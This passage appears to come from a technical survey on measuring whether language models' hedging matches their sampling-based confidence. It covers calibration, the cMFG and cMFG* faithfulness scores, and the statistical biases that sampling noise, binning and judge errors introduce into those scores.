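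Calibration is easier to fix. An evaluator computes Ĉ for a set of claims, has people label each claim true or false, and fits a curve that turns the score into a probability of being correct. Logistic regression is a common choice:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁ · Ĉ)))

The fitting procedure picks the b₀ and b₁ that make the observed labels most probable. If it gives b₀ = −1.5 and b₁ = 3, a claim with Ĉ = 1.0 has a 0.82 probability of being correct, and one with Ĉ = 0.5 has a 0.50 probability. A separate labelled set then shows whether these probabilities match the fraction of claims that are correct. Ilia and Aziz used a Bayesian version of this regression to put their seven measures on the same scale.

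The curve also accounts for the average effect of judge errors and of having few samples, so neither needs a separate correction. This holds only if new claims are scored with the same judge, number of samples and sampling settings as the labelled ones. A confidence of 1.0 from three samples is weaker evidence than 1.0 from twenty, so a curve fitted to three-sample estimates would be wrong for twenty-sample ones.

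Having more labels makes the estimated share of correct claims more precise. If 82 of 100 labelled claims with Ĉ = 1.0 are correct, the 95 per cent interval for the true share runs from 73 to 88 per cent. As long as b₁ is positive, the curve doesn't change the ranking of the claims or the AUROC. It can show that about 18 per cent of the uncontradicted claims are false, but it can't identify which ones.

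A curve fitted to one kind of question may also fail on another, as the gap between the law school test and GPQA suggests. It can fail even when the questions stay the same and the model's reasoning is switched on or off. Althoubi found that, for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, answers with higher token probability were more likely to be correct with reasoning off but more likely to be wrong with it on. A curve fitted to that measure in one mode would have given higher estimates to the answers more likely to be wrong in the other.

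Recalibration changes what the estimate means. If a model gives the same answer every time, the original estimate of 1.0 correctly describes its behaviour, while a recalibrated estimate of 0.82 describes how often such answers have turned out to be true. The original estimate is the one to compare with the model's wording when testing faithfulness, but the recalibrated one is more useful for deciding whether to believe the answer.

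## Comparing the estimate with how confident the model sounds

Suppose a model states without any hedge that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, but 40 per cent of its sampled answers contradict this. The model sounds certain, while its estimated confidence in the claim is only 0.6. Yona and colleagues introduced the contradiction-based measure to detect such mismatches. They pair it with a second number, the claim's decisiveness D(a), which describes how certain the claim sounds on a scale from 0 to 1. The faithfulness of a response is one minus the average gap between the two:

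F = 1 − (1/n) · Σ |D(a) − Ĉ(a)|

The sum runs over the response's n claims. The unhedged claim about the bridge has D = 1, so its faithfulness is 1 − |1 − 0.6| = 0.6. "The bridge probably opened in 1932", with a decisiveness of about 0.7, would score 0.9. Hedging lowers the score if the model never contradicts the claim. The score doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, so a false claim can score 1.

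### Scoring decisiveness

Yona and colleagues define decisiveness as the probability a reader would assign to a claim being true, judging only from the response. Earlier work recorded only whether a hedge was present, which treats "almost certainly" and "possibly" alike. In the 2024 procedure, a prompted judge model extracts each claim and scores its decisiveness in one step, guided by solved examples.

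Researchers check these scores against surveys in which people say what probability a phrase conveys. *MetaFaith* added hedges from such surveys to 300 short answers. Scores from the 2024 method had a correlation of only 0.210 with the survey averages, and the paper's own prompt raised this to 0.665. In a similar test, Gani and colleagues reached 0.884 with a newer judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Eikema and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.92 between GPT-5's scores and their own labels, but the answers came from a model they had trained to use a small set of hedges.

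The solved examples can confuse the judge. In the prompt that Gani and colleagues used, an example sentence with "probably" has a score of 0.689 and one with "likely" has 0.267, although the instructions rank "likely" above "probable". In a third example, the sentence is that there is little chance anyone other than a named man directed a film. Its score is 0.129, though most readers would conclude that he almost certainly directed it.

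### Averaging over levels of confidence

A plain average of F over a dataset depends heavily on how confident the model is. A model with an average confidence of 0.95 would score 0.95 without ever hedging. Yona and colleagues therefore use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten equal-width bins by estimated confidence, average F within each bin, then average the ten results.

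A model that never hedges gets a score equal to Ĉ on every answer. The score is about 0.05 in the lowest bin and 0.95 in the highest, so the model's cMFG is about 0.5. Other wordings unrelated to confidence score higher, although papers usually describe 0.5 as the score for such wording. The table assumes confidences are spread evenly over the whole scale.

| Wording, whatever the confidence | cMFG |
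|---|---|
| Always fully decisive (D = 1) | 0.50 |
| Decisiveness drawn at random, all levels equally likely | 0.67 |
| Always D = 0.7, roughly "probably" | 0.71 |
| Always D = 0.5, roughly "possibly" | 0.75 |

A model could thus score 0.75 by adding the same hedge to every answer, so a cMFG of 0.75 or less is no evidence that a model hedges the answers it is less confident in. Evaluators also need the correlation between D and Ĉ to check this.

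### Prompting

The five models tested in 2024 scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with a plain prompt. None of them hedged, so the weakness of the decisiveness judge hardly affects this result. The small excess over 0.5 does not suggest faithfulness, because binning alone raises the score of a model that never hedges to about 0.52. With 20 samples, Ĉ is always a multiple of 0.05, so a bin that runs from just above 0.1 up to 0.2 contains only the values 0.15 and 0.20, whose average is above the bin's midpoint.

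Asking the models to hedge when uncertain gave scores from 0.51 to 0.70. Gemini Ultra got the highest score on PopQA, but adding solved examples to the prompt reduced that score to 0.53. Yona and colleagues found only a weak correlation between decisiveness and confidence, even in two of the best combinations of model and prompt.

*MetaFaith* extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets, including math and science questions. Average scores were 0.36 to 0.54 with a plain prompt and 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several short prompts for each dataset. The wording of the request made little consistent difference. On three sets of factual questions, twelve more elaborate strategies, such as step-by-step instructions and personas, raised the best averages for five models to between 0.64 and 0.66.

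The method that gave the paper its name uses one language model to write system prompts that instruct another to reflect on its certainty and express it. These prompts improved faithfulness by up to 61 per cent, and human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple hedging prompt in 83 per cent of comparisons. However, the confidence values come from beam search, so they do not estimate contradiction rates.

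*MetaFaith* tested three methods designed to match confidence with truth, and none reliably helped. Temperature scaling had mixed effects, and the other two reduced cMFG from between 0.51 and 0.62 to below 0.30 in every case. In 2026, Yona and colleagues put the typical score of leading models at 0.5 to 0.7, and using the same hedge in every answer could still score higher.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

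Eikema and colleagues trained models on their own sampled answers, adding a hedge to each answer to match its estimated confidence. In one version, another language model worked the hedge into the sentence. In the other, a template appended a phrase such as "It is likely." The table shows cMFG on PopQA for three open models.

| | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo2 7B | OLMo2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
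| Prompt that asks for hedges | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Trained, hedge appended | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Trained, hedge within the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The larger OLMo2 model also scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two sets of questions it had not trained on. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. Training with a different set of hedges gave 0.80, so the result does not depend on the particular hedges.

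A score of 0.78 is only slightly above the 0.75 for a constant hedge, but the trained model did vary its wording. It used "impossible" in 34 per cent of its PopQA answers, "almost impossible" in 20 per cent and "certain" in 2 per cent. This high share of low-confidence phrases is plausible, because the model answered only 22 per cent of these questions correctly. An answer labelled "impossible" is still of little use to a user, even if the label faithfully reflects the model's confidence.

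In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a confidence score from 0 to 1 after every sentence. During training, the model wrote 32 responses to each question. The main reward was one minus the squared difference between the stated score and the sampling-based confidence, with smaller rewards for correct answers, calibration and format. The researchers also asked the model to predict how faithful its scores were. Responses with above-average faithfulness counted for more when this prediction was accurate. A second language model then turned the scores into hedges.

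The next table gives average scores over ten datasets, after training on 2,000 PopQA questions. The scores use cMFG*, a revised version of cMFG described below.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning as in Eikema and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without self-prediction | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning with self-prediction | 0.84 | 0.83 |
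| The same, with numbers rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

When prompted to hedge carefully, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. The Llama baseline may not be comparable with the other rows. On all ten datasets, it equals the cMFG that *MetaFaith* reported for the same model with its best short prompts, which suggests that the baseline figures use the older score. The comparison between the two kinds of reinforcement learning does not depend on this baseline.

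### Does a hedge have a stable meaning?

A model might use "perhaps" whenever its confidence is 0.9. Readers would misunderstand the word unless they knew that the model used it this way. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests 13 models on 11 datasets to see whether they use hedges this consistently. For each hedge, it averages the sampling-based confidence of the sentences that contain it, then checks how well this average predicts the confidence of new sentences with the same hedge.

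Within a dataset, the prediction was off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average. Some of this error is sampling noise. Even if every sentence with a given hedge had a true confidence of exactly 0.8, estimates from 20 samples would differ from 0.8 by 0.07 on average. When the new sentences came from another dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, and GPT-5's rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The same hedge therefore corresponds to different levels of confidence on different kinds of question.

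Average confidence also differed little between hedges, although the confidence of individual sentences covered nearly the whole scale. For most models, the hedges ranked in a similar order across datasets, partly because "no hedge" was counted as a hedge. Without it, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B.

Hedges are also weak evidence that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones. Wording alone separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56.

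### Sampling noise lowers the score

The faithfulness score uses the absolute value of D − Ĉ, so overestimates and underestimates of the true confidence do not cancel. If a model's confidence in a claim is exactly 0.5 and its wording conveys exactly 0.5, the closest possible estimates from five samples are 0.4 and 0.6, so the score can't exceed 0.9. For a perfectly faithful model and a perfect judge, the average score is one minus the average distance of a binomial proportion from its mean. The table gives this average.

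| True confidence, matched by the wording | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The noise does not change the average gap for a model that never hedges. Its D is 1, so the gap is 1 − Ĉ, which is never negative and averages 1 − C. Such a model scores 0.5 on average for the first claim at any N. Using few samples therefore shrinks the measured difference between a faithful model and one that never hedges.

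Squaring the gap would make the noise easy to remove. The average of (D − Ĉ)² is (D − C)² plus a noise term, C(1 − C)/N, and researchers could subtract an unbiased estimate of that term, Ĉ(1 − Ĉ)/(N − 1). The absolute gap has no such simple correction, but researchers can instead report the score that a perfectly faithful model would get with the same N.

### Binning on a noisy estimate

cMFG uses Ĉ twice, to measure the gap and to choose the bin. As with any sorting by a noisy estimate, some claims reach their bin by chance. If most claims in the dataset have high confidence, the average true confidence in a low bin is therefore higher than the bin suggests.

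Suppose the true confidences follow a Beta(4, 1) distribution, so they average 0.8 and few of them are low. Claims with an estimate of Ĉ then have an average true confidence of (4 + N · Ĉ)/(5 + N).

| Estimated confidence | Average true confidence, N = 10 | Average true confidence, N = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
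| 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

A faithful model words each claim according to its true confidence in that claim. Among claims with an estimated confidence of 0.3 from ten samples, its average decisiveness is 0.47, so it looks too decisive by 0.17. Among claims with the highest estimates, it looks slightly too hesitant. A chart of its decisiveness against estimated confidence would therefore be too flat, which resembles the usual finding that models don't hedge enough when they are unsure.

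cMFG magnifies the effect because all bins count equally. In this example with N = 20, only 2 per cent of the claims fall in the lowest three bins, but those bins determine 30 per cent of the score. A perfectly faithful model would get a cMFG of about 0.91, and one that never hedges about 0.53.

Using one half of the samples to choose the bin and the other half to measure confidence, as described earlier, removes this bias. Comparing the average confidence in each bin with the average decisiveness then removes most of the sampling noise. But the averages can match even when half of the bin's claims are too decisive and the other half too hesitant, so this comparison should be reported alongside the claim-by-claim score.

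### A judge that compresses the scale

The judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 compresses the range of true confidences, 0 to 1, into average estimates of 0.10 to 0.95. If the true confidences are spread evenly, this lowers a faithful model's score by 0.04 on average.

This judge makes faithful wording look too decisive for claims with confidence above two thirds and too hesitant for claims below that. Its error therefore partly offsets the bias from binning in the low bins. The two errors are unlikely to cancel exactly, since only one of them depends on N.

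Repeated judge errors do more damage. In the earlier example, no answer contradicted the claim, but the judge misread "Honolulu" and the claim got a confidence of 0.4. If the model stated that claim firmly, as it should, its faithfulness would be 0.4 instead of 1. Few claims on easy questions have low confidence, so such mistakes could account for much of the content of the low-confidence bins, and it is worth reading the claims there before concluding that a model fails to hedge.

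### Empty bins and cMFG*

Liu and colleagues criticise cMFG for relying on bins that may hold few answers or none. Suppose a model's confidences all lie between 0.6 and 1.0 and its wording matches them perfectly. Six of the ten bins are then empty. If each empty bin counts as 0.5, the model scores (4 · 1 + 6 · 0.5)/10 = 0.70. Skipping them gives 1.0 and counting them as zero gives 0.4, so the score depends mostly on how empty bins are counted. A bin with two answers is not much better than an empty one, because its average depends mostly on chance but gets the same weight as the average of a bin with 700.

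Their replacement, cMFG*, sorts the answers by estimated confidence and divides them into bins with equal numbers of answers. It then weights each bin by its width w on the confidence scale:

cMFG* = Σ w_j · F_j / Σ w_j

where F_j is the average faithfulness in bin j. Suppose three bins cover 0.40 to 0.80, 0.80 to 0.95 and 0.95 to 1.00, with average faithfulness of 0.60, 0.85 and 0.98. The result is (0.40 · 0.60 + 0.15 · 0.85 + 0.05 · 0.98)/0.60 = 0.69. Without the weights it would be 0.81, because two of the three bins lie near the top. Gani and colleagues adopted the same score for reasoning traces, whose average confidences often cover a narrow range.

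cMFG* repairs the empty and sparse bins. It leaves the other errors in place, because it still measures |D − Ĉ| with the same noisy samples and the same judge, and still sorts claims by the estimate it then uses to score them.

Switching from cMFG to cMFG* also changes what a given score means. The bins now cover only the range between the model's lowest and highest confidence, and a model that never hedges scores roughly the midpoint of that range. If its confidences run from 0.4 to 1.0, it gets about 0.70, and wording every answer at D = 0.7 would give it 0.85. The switch raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.54 to 0.70 and GPT-5 from 0.51 to 0.61, but some of that rise may come from a narrower range and not from any match between wording and confidence. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 0.59 to 0.66, so the switch also reversed the order of the two Gemini models. Researchers who report cMFG* should therefore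 also give the range and the model's score without hedging.

Tied estimates cause another problem. Suppose 600 of 1,000 claims have an estimate of exactly 1.0 and the next value down is 0.95. Five of the ten bins then have zero width and no weight, and the sixth has a width of 0.025, so the score depends almost entirely on the other 400 claims.

### Training on the estimate

A model trained to match Ĉ can learn the estimate's errors as well as the model's actual confidence, and a test with the same estimate would not reveal them. Suppose a claim has a true confidence of 0.5, but ten training samples happen to give an estimate of 0.7, and the model learns to phrase the claim with a confidence of 0.7. Its faithfulness is 1.0 when scored with the same ten samples but averages 0.79 when scored with ten new ones. A model that had learned 0.5 would average 0.88 on new samples.

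Using new samples and new questions, as both training studies did, removes the benefit of memorising chance results but does not expose errors that the judge makes consistently. A model trained on the compressed estimates above would learn to sound 0.95 certain of a claim it never contradicts, and the same judge would rate this wording as perfectly faithful. An accurate judge would find an average gap of 0.04 over the whole scale.

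Eikema and colleagues trained on verdicts from a DeBERTa classifier and tested with GPT-5 as the judge, so their gains can't come from fitting one judge's biases. If anything, differences between the judges lowered the measured score. When their best model did worse than the original, it was mostly on high-confidence questions, where its answers sounded less certain than they should have. This would happen if the DeBERTa classifier flagged contradictions that weren't there.

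Liu and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the judge, with the same prompt, for both the reward and the test. They checked 300 of its verdicts by hand and found nearly all of them correct, which limits how much the model could gain by fitting the judge's mistakes. For the version in words, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both chose the hedges and scored their decisiveness. Scores from a different model would show whether the hedges convey the same confidence to other readers.

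A model can also close the gap between wording and confidence by becoming more repetitive, which a different judge wouldn't detect. If, for each question, the model firmly gave the same answer in every sample, D and Ĉ would both be 1. cMFG would then have nine empty bins, and cMFG* would have no range of confidence to average over. Comparing the distribution of Ĉ before and after training would reveal such a collapse. Liu and colleagues report that their trained models were about equally faithful at all levels of confidence on PopQA, which suggests that no collapse occurred there.
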